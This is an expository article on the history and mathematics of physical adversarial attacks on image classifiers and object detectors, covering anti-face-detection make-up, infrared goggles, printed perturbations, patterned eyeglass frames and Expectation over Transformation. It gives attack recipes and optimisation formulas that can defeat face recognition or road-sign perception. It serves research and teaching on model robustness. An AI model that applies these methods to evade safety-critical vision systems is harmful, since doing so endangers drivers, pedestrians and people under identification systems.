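# Physical-world attacks on image classifiers and their exchange of methods with attacks on object detectors

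## What classifiers and detectors do, and which was attacked first

A physical-world attack makes a computer vision model misread an image by changing an object, the light falling on it or the camera lens. Black and white stickers on a stop sign, a printed poster or patterned glasses frames can all have this effect. Most of the models attacked are image classifiers or object detectors. An image classifier gives one label, or a probability for each possible label, to a whole image. An object detector finds any number of objects in a scene and gives each of them a box, a label and a confidence score. Attack methods have passed from classifiers to detectors and sometimes back, although a pattern that fools a classifier may have no effect on a detector shown the same object.

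### One photograph, two kinds of output

Suppose a camera on a car photographs a street with a stop sign, a parked van and two pedestrians. To a computer, the photograph is a long list of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. A classifier turns this list into a much shorter one, with a score for each label that its designers chose in advance. Finally, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) gives the probability of a label as e raised to that label's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each label's score. For example, suppose a classifier has three labels and scores "stop" at 4, "speed limit" at 2 and "yield" at 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities always add up to one. If a sign classifier has no label for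 "no sign here", its top-scoring label will be a sign whatever the picture contains.

The full street photograph is a poor input for a road-sign classifier. When an image holds several objects, a classifier outputs only the class of the most dominant one (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*), which here might well be the van. A person or another program therefore has to locate the sign first, crop the photograph to it and resize the crop for the classifier. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) gives the input size of two such classifiers as 32 by 32 pixels.

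A detector takes the whole photograph and has to find the objects in it as well as classify them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes a detector's output as a set of triples (b, c, s), where b is a bounding box, c a class label and s a confidence score. For the street scene, a good detector would return four triples, one each for the sign, the van and the two pedestrians, and for an empty road it would return none.

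YOLO v2 ("You Only Look Once") is a common target of attacks. As Eykholt and colleagues describe it, the network divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it predicts the coordinates of the centre, the width, the height, the probability that the box contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The program then multiplies the probability that the box contains an object by the probability of its most likely class, and discards the box if the product is below a threshold (0.1 in Eykholt and colleagues' experiments). A step called non-max suppression removes redundant boxes that overlap heavily.

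Multiplying a box's confidence by its class probability lets an attacker hide an object by lowering the confidence alone, an option that a classifier doesn't offer. A box with confidence 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 and is kept. If stickers lower the confidence to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09 and the box is discarded, even though the stop-sign probability is still 0.9. However, the attacker must also suppress the neighbouring boxes, since any one of them may still detect the sign.

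Faster R-CNN, another frequent target, instead proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels each region. Lu and colleagues note that the labelling step in a detector is itself a classifier, which partly explains why methods for attacking one can be used on the other. They also note that the comparison is imperfect, because a detector's boxes seldom fit an object exactly and, in YOLO, pixels outside a box can influence its label.

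### Loss, gradient and the adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The usual way to make one is to adapt the method used to train models. Training relies on a loss function, which measures how badly a model's output fits a given label. For most classifiers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label, as in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). In the example above, the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.844, so the loss is 0.17. If the probability were 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the average loss over many labelled images. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

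The gradient supplies the directions. It is a list with one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Where the entry is positive the attacker brightens the pixel, and where it is negative the attacker darkens it. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients for training, yields all the entries at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

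x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, J the loss, ∇J its gradient with respect to the image, and ε a small number that caps the change to any one pixel value.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a tiny change to each pixel can have a large effect on the output, starting from a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5, which is far larger than the gap of 2 between "stop" and "speed limit" in the example. On the scale of the network that they attacked, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Random noise of the same strength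 changes the score far less because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the method to work, and their results support this. On a simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On a deeper network for all ten digits, it reached 89.4%. Both tests used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which visibly changes the images but leaves the digits readable to people.

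*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had introduced the term "adversarial examples" slightly earlier, for images found by a slower search for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search could make a well-known classifier of everyday images label a series of different pictures "ostrich". Digit classifiers still read about half of the images correctly when the images had random noise with a standard deviation of 1, but none when they had adversarial distortion about one-sixteenth as strong.

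Most later attacks take many small steps instead of one. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, recomputed the gradient, stepped again, and clipped the result so that no value differed from the original by more than ε. To cause a particular mistake, an attacker can use the same loop but put the desired wrong label into the loss and lower the loss instead of raising it. Attacking a detector requires a different loss, because the attacker has to deal with a set of boxes, each with its own confidence and class probabilities, rather than a single probability.

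### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A targeted attack aims for one specific wrong answer, such as getting a stop sign classified as "Speed Limit 45". An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. Untargeted attacks are easier, so success rates for the two are not comparable. An attacker can also try to make a detector report no object where there is one, which is called a disappearance attack. A plain classifier has no real equivalent because it always returns some label.

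In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no such access. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) adds a gray-box category for partial access. It also describes how to attack a closed model, either by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs on many queries or by building the attack on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the target. An attack built on one model is said to transfer if it succeeds against another. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer at the very beginning, but it was uneven. Among six digit classifiers, examples made for one model caused error rates from 2% to 87% on another. A white-box result is therefore little evidence of how an attack would perform on a model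 that the attacker cannot inspect.

Most early physical work nonetheless used white-box tests. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, give two reasons for choosing them. An attacker might approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, and anyone designing a defence needs to know what the strongest attacker could do. The second reason applies even if attackers cannot reverse-engineer the model.

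This assumes a digital perturbation, in which the attacker edits the stored image. Someone who can do that to a car's camera feed already controls part of the car's internal systems. A more realistic attacker can only alter the sign itself, before the camera records it. Eykholt and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, described the difficulties this creates. Digital attacks usually spread the perturbation over the entire image, but a physical attacker can't alter the background behind a stop sign, which also changes as the car moves. Changes of a brightness level or two, which people don't notice but which can fool a classifier, may be too faint for a camera to register. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and they distort those that they can. The distance, angle and light also differ from one frame to the next.

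*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* writes the image that reaches the model as A(x, p, τ), where x is the scene, p is the printed patch, and τ is the scale, rotation, viewpoint and lighting at capture. Unlike a digital attacker, who solves for one known image, a physical attacker picks p once and has little control over τ, so the pattern must work over a range of conditions. In practice, this leads to perturbations that are plainly visible but confined to one area, where they can pass for graffiti or a poster.

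### Which came first

The earliest attacks used hand-made camouflage against face detectors, from about 2010. Perturbations that a computer optimises against a model came later, and researchers showed them on classifiers in 2016 and 2017 before extending them to detectors from late 2017. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues attacked classifiers with printed images, and Sharif and colleagues made glasses frames to fool face-recognition models. In 2017, Eykholt's group built Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), the method behind the stop-sign stickers, for road-sign classifiers and then adapted it to detectors.

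The evidence that classifiers were attacked first is good because it comes from both sides of a dispute. Eykholt and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, contrast their attack on detectors with all earlier physical work, which "focused on *classifiers*". They had an interest in calling their own work new, but Lu and colleagues, who disputed the importance of the stop-sign result, had written in October 2017 that every attack they knew of targeted a classifier. That claim was slightly too broad, since digital attacks on detection models already existed. Lu's group had also tried physical stop signs on a detector earlier that year, with little success.

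Even so, the stop-sign stickers sometimes appear in lists of attacks on detectors. Yuan and Zhang (2026) list them this way in *AdvScene*, a framework for testing printed patches in reconstructed scenes. In their related-work appendix, they correctly start with printed images and patches for classifiers, but then include "robust physical perturbations for traffic signs" among later work that "extended these attacks to object detection". They cite the 2017 paper for this, which has "Visual Classification" in its title and in which Eykholt and colleagues call attacks on detectors "out of the scope". The 2018 paper would have been a suitable citation. Yuan and Zhang also credit RP2 with a measure of how well a printer can reproduce a pattern, but Eykholt and colleagues took that measure from Sharif's work on glasses.

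Other surveys separate the classifier and detector versions of RP2. Mei and colleagues discuss RP2 under image classification, as does *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the detector version separately, under its own name, RP2D.

The mistake is easy to make because largely the same team published both stop-sign attacks within about a year, under one method name and with the same kind of sign. It is also easy to make because a self-driving car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. Lu and colleagues argued that hardly anyone needs a road-sign classifier except as a component of a detector. They treated the 2017 set-up as a proxy for a detector, with the crop in place of the predicted box. As support, they pointed to pictures in the paper that show boxes around distant signs. In the published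 version, Eykholt and colleagues explain that they drew those boxes by hand as a visual guide.

The balance of later research probably adds to the confusion. Mei and colleagues observe that most work on attacking classifiers has stayed digital, while much of the work on detectors is physical, so a newcomer to physical attacks will mostly read about detectors. And because face camouflage began with detectors, anyone who doesn't distinguish hand-made patterns from optimised ones can easily conclude that detectors were attacked first.

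Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos of the 2017 stop signs, and both detectors still found the signs. The high success rates reported for those signs therefore apply to classifiers working on cropped images, not to detectors.

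## Face camouflage and printed adversarial images, 2010 to 2016

Adam Harvey designed the make-up and hairstyles in *CV Dazzle* in 2010, for his master's thesis at New York University, to hide faces from detection software. The name refers to dazzle, the bold paintwork that disguised the size and heading of warships in the First World War. The software of the time could not find the faces of Harvey's models, though people could still see them. In 2012 a Japanese group achieved a similar effect with infrared lamps on a pair of goggles. Both projects exploited the workings of the Viola-Jones face detector, then the standard program for the task.

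### How the Viola-Jones detector finds a face

In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones (2004) search for faces by deciding whether each square window of a greyscale image contains one. The smallest window is 24 by 24 pixels. The program scans the whole image with windows of this size and then repeats the scan with larger ones, using 12 sizes for an image of 384 by 288 pixels.

Within each window, the program computes features that compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The simplest feature is the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle minus the sum in an adjacent rectangle of the same size. Eyes usually lie in shadow, so a strip across the eyes tends to be darker than one across the upper cheeks. Suppose each strip contains 50 pixels, with an average brightness of 70 at the eyes and 120 at the cheeks. The feature's value is then 50 × (120 − 70) = 2,500. If the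 threshold is 1,000, the window gets a vote for "face". Pale make-up that raises the average brightness of the eye strip to 110 cuts the value to 500, which is below the threshold, so the window no longer gets that vote.

A window has about 160,000 possible features of this kind, and a training procedure called AdaBoost picks out a small number of useful ones. Even these are poor judges on their own. The first features that it picks have error rates of 10% to 30%, and later ones 40% to 50%. The program therefore combines them in a weighted vote, and a window passes if

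α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₜhₜ ≥ ½ (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ)

Each h is 1 if that feature indicates a face and 0 if it doesn't, and each α is a weight, larger for more accurate features.

The complete detector has 38 such combined votes, or stages, arranged in a cascade with the quickest first. The program drops a window as soon as it fails a stage, which saves a great deal of time because almost every window in a photograph contains no face. On a test set with 75 million windows and only 507 faces, Viola and Jones's program needed an average of 270 processor instructions per window, although the full cascade takes more than 80,000 operations.

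The cascade also makes hiding easier, because a face must pass all 38 stages to be detected and a disguise only has to make it fail one. Each stage therefore has to be lenient. If each independently passed 99% of faces, only 68% of faces would get through all of them. However, the program tests many overlapping windows around each face, and the disguise has to work on nearly all of them. One or two detections usually don't matter, since most programs report a face only where several overlap.

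A recognition system cannot identify a face that its detector misses, because every later step starts from the detector's box. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, list the usual later steps: locating the eyes, nose and mouth, straightening the face, converting it to a list of numbers, and comparing those numbers with the people on file. They also give a practical reason for attacking detection. If Facebook detected a face but failed to recognise it, the site could still ask the user's friends who it was, but it generally did not ask about a face it had not detected.

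The earliest physical attacks targeted a detector because every later step depended on detection and because many systems used the same freely available detector.

### Make-up and infrared light

To find out what the detector responded to, Harvey generated the most face-like images he could with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies the best candidates so far. These images showed that the detector relied heavily on the dark areas around the eyes, the bridge of the nose, the shadow under the nose and the symmetry of the face. Guided by these results, he designed the patterns by hand, using make-up that reversed light and dark areas and hair that covered part of the nose bridge or one eye.

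Harvey reports testing five looks against four ready-made versions of the detector in OpenCV, a free software library. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations, and only the first look failed, against the version for faces in profile. The tests used a few still photographs with passport-style pose and lighting, and Harvey warns that overhead light would move the shadows and change the outcome. The results show that make-up and hair can defeat the detector, but not how often they would do so on a street. In the text for his 2010 thesis show, Harvey offered protection against "face detection, tracking and recognition", but he now stresses that the original designs targeted only detection.

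The Japanese goggles were better tested. The first paper on them dates from October 2012, according to the publication list of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, and the full evaluation followed in September 2013. That evaluation, *Privacy Visor* (Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen, 2013), starts from a trained detector and adds up its features across the face to find where brightness matters most. Since a lamp can only brighten, the researchers chose places that should be dark for the features to match. They fixed 11 small lamps with a peak wavelength of 870 nanometres around the eyes and nose. People cannot see light beyond about 780 nanometres, but camera sensors respond up to about 1,100.

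Yamada and colleagues photographed ten people from three angles at distances of 1 to 20 metres. Each person posed without the goggles, wearing them with the infrared lamps off, and wearing them with the lamps on. In the first two conditions, the detector found all ten faces from the front at any distance under 16 metres, and from 20 degrees to the side at any distance under 11 metres. With the lamps on, it found no faces. The unlit goggles serve as a control, so the infrared light must have caused the difference. However, the room was dim (67.5 lux) and the camera used a long exposure of a tenth of a second. In daylight, the lamps would probably contribute much less to the picture. The goggles needed batteries, and in October 2013 Yamada and colleagues presented a version that used light-absorbing and reflecting material instead of lamps.

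By early 2016 neither disguise was dependable. Wilber and colleagues uploaded photographs to Facebook and found that its detector could locate a face behind the infrared goggles and another under Dazzle-style make-up. It missed some faces in both disguises, but they give no count. They also tested simpler changes on 100 photographs of celebrities. Facebook found 21% of the faces when a thick black bar covered the eyes and 2% when the bar was white. They suggest that white removes the shadows around the eyes that detectors use as a cue, which is also how the goggles worked. Scarves gave much less protection. Facebook found 88% of the people wearing them in one collection and 57% in another, where the scarves tended to cover the nose as well.

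According to Harvey, security systems stopped using the Viola-Jones detector between about 2013 and 2016 and now use neural networks instead. Since 2016 he has advised against using his first five looks, and in 2020 he released two new ones for the newer software. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, similarly warns that there is no reason to trust current products without serious testing, and that even a design that passes may stop working when the software changes.

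### Photographs of printed adversarial images

In July 2016 Kurakin and colleagues took a different approach, computing perturbations from a classifier's gradient and then printing the results. They wanted to know whether the faint changes used in digital attacks would survive a printer and a phone camera, and they deliberately did nothing to help them survive. Their target was Inception v3, a neural network that classifies everyday images. They compared three ways of making the perturbation. The first was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. The second, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps of size α:

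x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

As before, J is the loss and y the true label, and Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. For an ε of 16, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of size 1. The third method aims for a particular wrong label, so it lowers the loss instead of raising it:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y_LL)))

Here y_LL is the least likely class, the label to which the model gives the lowest probability for the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues chose this target because many of the model's labels are similar, so an untargeted attack might only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Targeting the least likely class might instead make it label a dog as an aeroplane.

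They printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer, several pairs to a sheet, with a QR code in each corner. They then photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program located the four codes, warped the photograph until the codes were in their known positions, and cut out each image as a square of the original size. If the program couldn't find one of the codes, it discarded the photograph, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images. Because this process corrected any tilt and returned every image to the scale for which the attack was made, the experiment tested the printer and the camera but hardly tested distance or angle.

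Each combination of method and ε had its own random sample of 102 images. The table shows the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly at an ε of 16, the largest perturbation in the print tests. A viewer would notice a perturbation of this size only as slight noise, if at all.

| Method | Clean, digital | Clean, photographed | Adversarial, digital | Adversarial, photographed | Destruction rate |
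|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on the digital files, where the classifier got only 1.0% of images right, but it was the weakest on photographs, where accuracy rose to 60.0%. Some of the remaining errors came from printing and photographing the images, which also made the classifier misread more of the clean ones. Compared with clean photographs, the least-likely-class perturbation lowered accuracy by only 11 percentage points, while the fast method lowered it by 43. Differences of a few points between rows mean little with samples this small, but the gap between these two methods is much too large to be chance.

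The destruction rate in the last column measures how often printing and photographing undo an attack. Kurakin and colleagues define it as

d = (number of successful digital attacks that the photograph reverses) ÷ (number of successful digital attacks)

The destruction rate is the fraction of successful attacks that stop working once the images are printed and photographed, so that the classifier gives the correct label again. An attack is successful if the classifier labels the clean image correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly. For example, suppose the classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 clean images, and the perturbation makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. If it labels 10 of the 50 correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

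Photographing the images reversed 12.5% of the fast method's attacks (the destruction rate), but it also caused the classifier to misread some images that it had got right in digital form. The two effects roughly cancelled, so accuracy barely moved, from 36.3% to 36.4%. Smaller perturbations survived less often, and at an ε of 2 the fast method's destruction rate was 61.1%.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how fine their perturbations are. The fast method moves nearly every pixel by the full ε. The iterative methods adjust pixels step by step, often by less than ε in total, and their effect depends on a precise combination of pixel values. A camera disrupts this combination by blurring neighbouring pixels together and adding noise. For example, if one pixel is 5 levels too bright and its neighbour 5 levels too dark, averaging the two removes the perturbation.

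Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers applied single distortions to 1,000 digital images. Changes in brightness and contrast, which leave the pattern of differences between pixels largely intact, reversed fewer than 5% of the attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression reversed up to 80% or 90% of attacks made with the iterative methods. In the second experiment, the researchers printed only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with high confidence, as a careful attacker might. This made the fast method more effective, and the classifier was right on only 5.1% of the photographs. But for the least-likely-class method, accuracy on photographs rose to 87.5%, compared with 60.0% when the images were chosen at random. High confidence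 on the digital file was apparently a sign of fine tuning that a camera destroys.

These tests assumed full access to the model. Kurakin and colleagues also tested printed images on a phone app that used a different classifier. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the adversarial versions. They demonstrated this on a few images and did not report a success rate.

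### Eyeglass frames with a computed pattern

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues presented an attack designed from the start to be printed. They attacked face recognition, the step after detection, in which a neural network assigns a cropped and straightened face to one of a set of known people. The network is therefore an image classifier with people as its labels. Sharif and colleagues call an untargeted attack on such a system "dodging" and a targeted one "impersonation".

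They first let the attack change any pixel on the face, and it always succeeded on digital images, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than ten times the size of the perturbation. Nor could anyone apply such a faint pattern to a real face. They therefore let the colours change as much as necessary, but only on a pair of thick eyeglass frames covering about 6.5% of the image.

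To find the pattern r for impersonating a person t, their program minimises

Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum is over photographs x of the wearer, and L is the classification loss, which is low when the network identifies the wearer as t. For dodging, the program instead raises the loss for the wearer's true identity. Using 30 to 50 photographs rather than one makes the pattern less dependent on a particular pose or expression. At each step, the program also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip on the face. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) extended this idea to a much wider range of viewing conditions the following year.

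TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the colours change between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The sum runs over all pixel positions i, j. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.5 whose two neighbours are also 0.5 adds nothing. If the neighbours are 0.2 and 0.9, it adds √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Keeping this term low produces smooth patches of colour. A camera can record these more reliably than sharp contrasts between single pixels, and they look more like an ordinary design.

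NPS is the non-printability score. For a single pixel of colour p̂, it is the product of the distances from p̂ to every colour p in a set P of printable colours:

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|

If p̂ exactly matches a printable colour, one of the distances is zero and so is the product. With two printable colours, a colour at distances of 0.1 and 0.8 from them scores 0.08, while one at distances of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.30. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Sharif and colleagues used 30 printable colours chosen from a photograph of a printed palette. They set the constants κ₁ and κ₂, which weight smoothness and printability against success in fooling the classifier, to 0.15 and 0.25.

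Printing a pair of eyeglass frames cost about 22 cents. Three of the researchers wore them in front of a camera, in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, with the wearers included in both groups. Dodging succeeded on 97% to 100% of the photographs in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the standard frames failed completely, perhaps because the wearer was the only one of the 10 people who wore glasses in the training photographs. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, worked on 80% of his photographs.

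Impersonation was less consistent. Four of the six attempts succeeded on about 88% to 100% of the photographs, including one in which the smaller network identified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two, which targeted Clive Owen and Colin Powell, succeeded on only about 16%. A real system would normally require a minimum probability before accepting a match. When Sharif and colleagues added such a threshold, two attempts stayed at 100%, two fell to 75% and 48%, and the Owen and Powell attempts fell to zero.

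The impersonation results are more convincing than the dodging results. Sharif and colleagues compared photographs of people wearing the patterned frames with photographs of the same people without them, and they don't report a physical test with plain frames or a random pattern. Part of the dodging effect may therefore come from wearing something unusual. A digital experiment in the same paper makes this more plausible, because randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition by Face++, a commercial service, in several images. A random pattern is very unlikely, however, to make a network identify the wearer as one particular stranger in every photograph.

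Kurakin and colleagues compared their attack with the one Sharif and colleagues developed at about the same time. They note that their own attack could change every pixel but only slightly, while Sharif's could make large changes but only to the eyeglass frames.

### Computed attacks on the face detector

Sharif and colleagues also adapted their method to attack the Viola-Jones face detector. The detector finds faces but does not identify people, so they replaced the classification loss with the total score from one stage of its cascade, which they tried to push below the threshold for passing that stage. Each feature in the cascade adds one of two values to the score, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. They therefore replaced each feature's hard threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve whose gradient shows which way to change each pixel.

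They hid 19 of 20 faces from the whole detector by attacking only its first stage. The changes averaged 16 brightness levels and were often conspicuous. When they added accessories to the pictures first, such as a blond wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses, they hid all 20 faces with changes averaging only 3 levels. They did all of this digitally and left physical tests for later work. Some later accounts blur the digital and physical results. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, credit the printed frames with defeating both face recognition and the Viola-Jones detector, but the frames people wore were tested only against recognition.

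McCoyd and Wagner (2016) computed an attack on this detector that worked through a camera. In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, they tried to make the detector report a face where people would see none. They started with a picture of a face. Their program repeatedly picked a random pixel, moved it towards white and kept the change only if the detector still found a face. After thousands of steps, the picture looked like abstract dots. The program used only the detector's yes-or-no answer and needed no gradient.

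The first images made this way fooled the detector as files but failed when McCoyd and Wagner displayed them on a tablet and filmed it with a webcam. They then measured how the tablet and webcam altered an image, and wrote a simulation that reproduced the blur, noise, uneven brightness and loss of contrast. The program now kept a change only if the detector found a face in all ten simulated captures. In the best case, the detector found a face in 97% of real captures. But the simulation matched real captures only roughly, and two earlier images from the same run passed every simulated test but only 18% and 9% of the real ones. The method also failed when they used a granite texture instead of white. Only McCoyd and Wagner themselves judged whether a picture still looked like a face.

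McCoyd and Wagner's paper dates from August 2016, about a month after the first version of Kurakin and colleagues' paper. If an older detector like Viola-Jones counts, computed physical attacks on classifiers therefore came only slightly before those on detectors. For detectors based on neural networks, such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, the gap was more than a year.

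## Perturbations that survive changes of distance and angle, 2017

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues fooled a classifier with printed images, which they photographed from roughly straight ahead and corrected for tilt and scale before running the classifier. This was easier than fooling a classifier that receives uncorrected images from a moving car. A road sign grows larger from one frame to the next, and it appears at an angle whenever the car turns or changes lanes.

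In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier experimenters had photographed each image only once, from close up. Lu and colleagues printed stop signs on A4 paper, some with a perturbation made in many small gradient steps, and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the perturbed ones. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had almost no effect. They asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under "many or most viewing conditions". If not, they thought, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

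OpenAI replied within about a week. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples break easily. One of them was a picture of a tabby cat that the Inception v3 network labelled "desktop computer". Enlarging it by a factor of 1.002, which adds about 0.6 of a pixel to its 299-pixel width, restored the correct label. But the search that produced this picture had considered only one view of it, and an attacker can search for a picture that works in many.

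### Expectation over Transformation

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is the method that Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for this purpose. It starts from the ordinary targeted attack on a single image, which solves the problem

maximise log P(ŷ | x̂), with every pixel of x̂ within ε of x

Here x is the original image, x̂ the altered one, ŷ the attacker's chosen label, and P the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Maximising the logarithm is the same as minimising the usual classification loss for ŷ. Because the problem involves only one view, its solution can depend on an exact alignment of pixels that a slight rotation destroys.

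To avoid this, the attacker first decides which changes the image is likely to undergo. A transformation t might be a rotation by 10 degrees combined with a slight darkening, and T is the whole range of such transformations, with a probability for each. The new problem is

maximise E[log P(ŷ | t(x̂))], with t drawn at random from T and the same limit on x̂

where E is the average over the random draws. The attacker can't compute this average exactly, because T usually contains infinitely many transformations. However, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a small random sample gives a usable estimate. The attack repeats four steps:

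1. Draw N random transformations t₁, …, t_N from T.
2. Apply each of them to the current x̂ to get N different views, and run the classifier on every view.
3. Average the N losses, and use backpropagation to trace the gradient through the classifier and the transformations to the pixels of x̂.
4. Move x̂ a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and clip it to stay within ε of x.

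As a formula, steps 3 and 4 are

x̂ ← Clip(x̂ + (α/N) · Σ ∇ log P(ŷ | tᵢ(x̂)))

with α as the step size. The attack draws new transformations every time it returns to step 1.

For example, suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a stop sign "speed limit" and has two candidate perturbations. The table shows the probability the classifier assigns to "speed limit" for each perturbation at three camera angles.

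| Perturbation | −20° | 0° | 20° | Loss at 0° | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

An attack optimized only for the head-on view selects A, whose loss there is nearly zero. EOT selects B, which is less effective from the front but works at all three angles. The logarithm increases B's advantage, since a single probability of 0.02 adds 3.9 to the total loss, more than B's losses at all three angles combined.

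This happens because changing a pixel can have different effects in different views. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the log-probability of "speed limit" at a rate of 0.6 in the head-on view, but lowers it at rates of 0.2 and 0.7 in the other two. An attack optimized only for the head-on view brightens the pixel. EOT uses the average rate, −0.1, so it darkens the pixel slightly. The effects of fine details tend to change sign between views and mostly cancel, while broad features that have the same effect in every view build up.

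Athalye and Sutskever compared three attacks on one photograph of a cat, all with an ε of 0.05. The classifier had to label the altered image "oil filter" at every zoom from 1× to 5×. The single-view attack worked only at 1×. A second attack averaged the loss over five fixed zooms (1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×) and worked at those five, but not in between. Only EOT, with its random zooms, worked over the whole range. The second result shows that averaging isn't enough by itself, because if the views are fixed, the search can find a pattern that suits only those views.

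Athalye repeats the test with rotation in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*. The program averages over 10 random rotations between −45 and 45 degrees at each of 300 steps, and the classifier labels the resulting cat image "guacamole" throughout that range. A version optimized for a single view failed at 22.5 degrees. This is weaker evidence for averaging than the zoom test, because the robust version also had an ε four times as large.

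Covering more kinds of change generally requires a larger perturbation, and therefore a larger ε, so an image that only has to survive rotation can look closer to the original than one that must also survive shifts and rescaling. EOT gives no guarantee for views outside T. If T is too broad, no solution exists. For example, no perturbation could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

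### The 3D-printed turtle and baseball

In October 2017 Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published an extended version of the paper that applied EOT to solid objects. The attacker alters an object's texture, the flat colour image that wraps around a 3D model, but not its shape. Each random transformation places the object and the camera in some position and renders a picture. During rendering, the program records which spot on the texture each pixel shows, and backpropagation uses this record to pass the gradient from the pixels to those spots. Spots on the far side get no gradient from that view, but other random views show them. The researchers penalised the average colour difference between the altered and unaltered object across the rendered views, rather than capping the change to each pixel.

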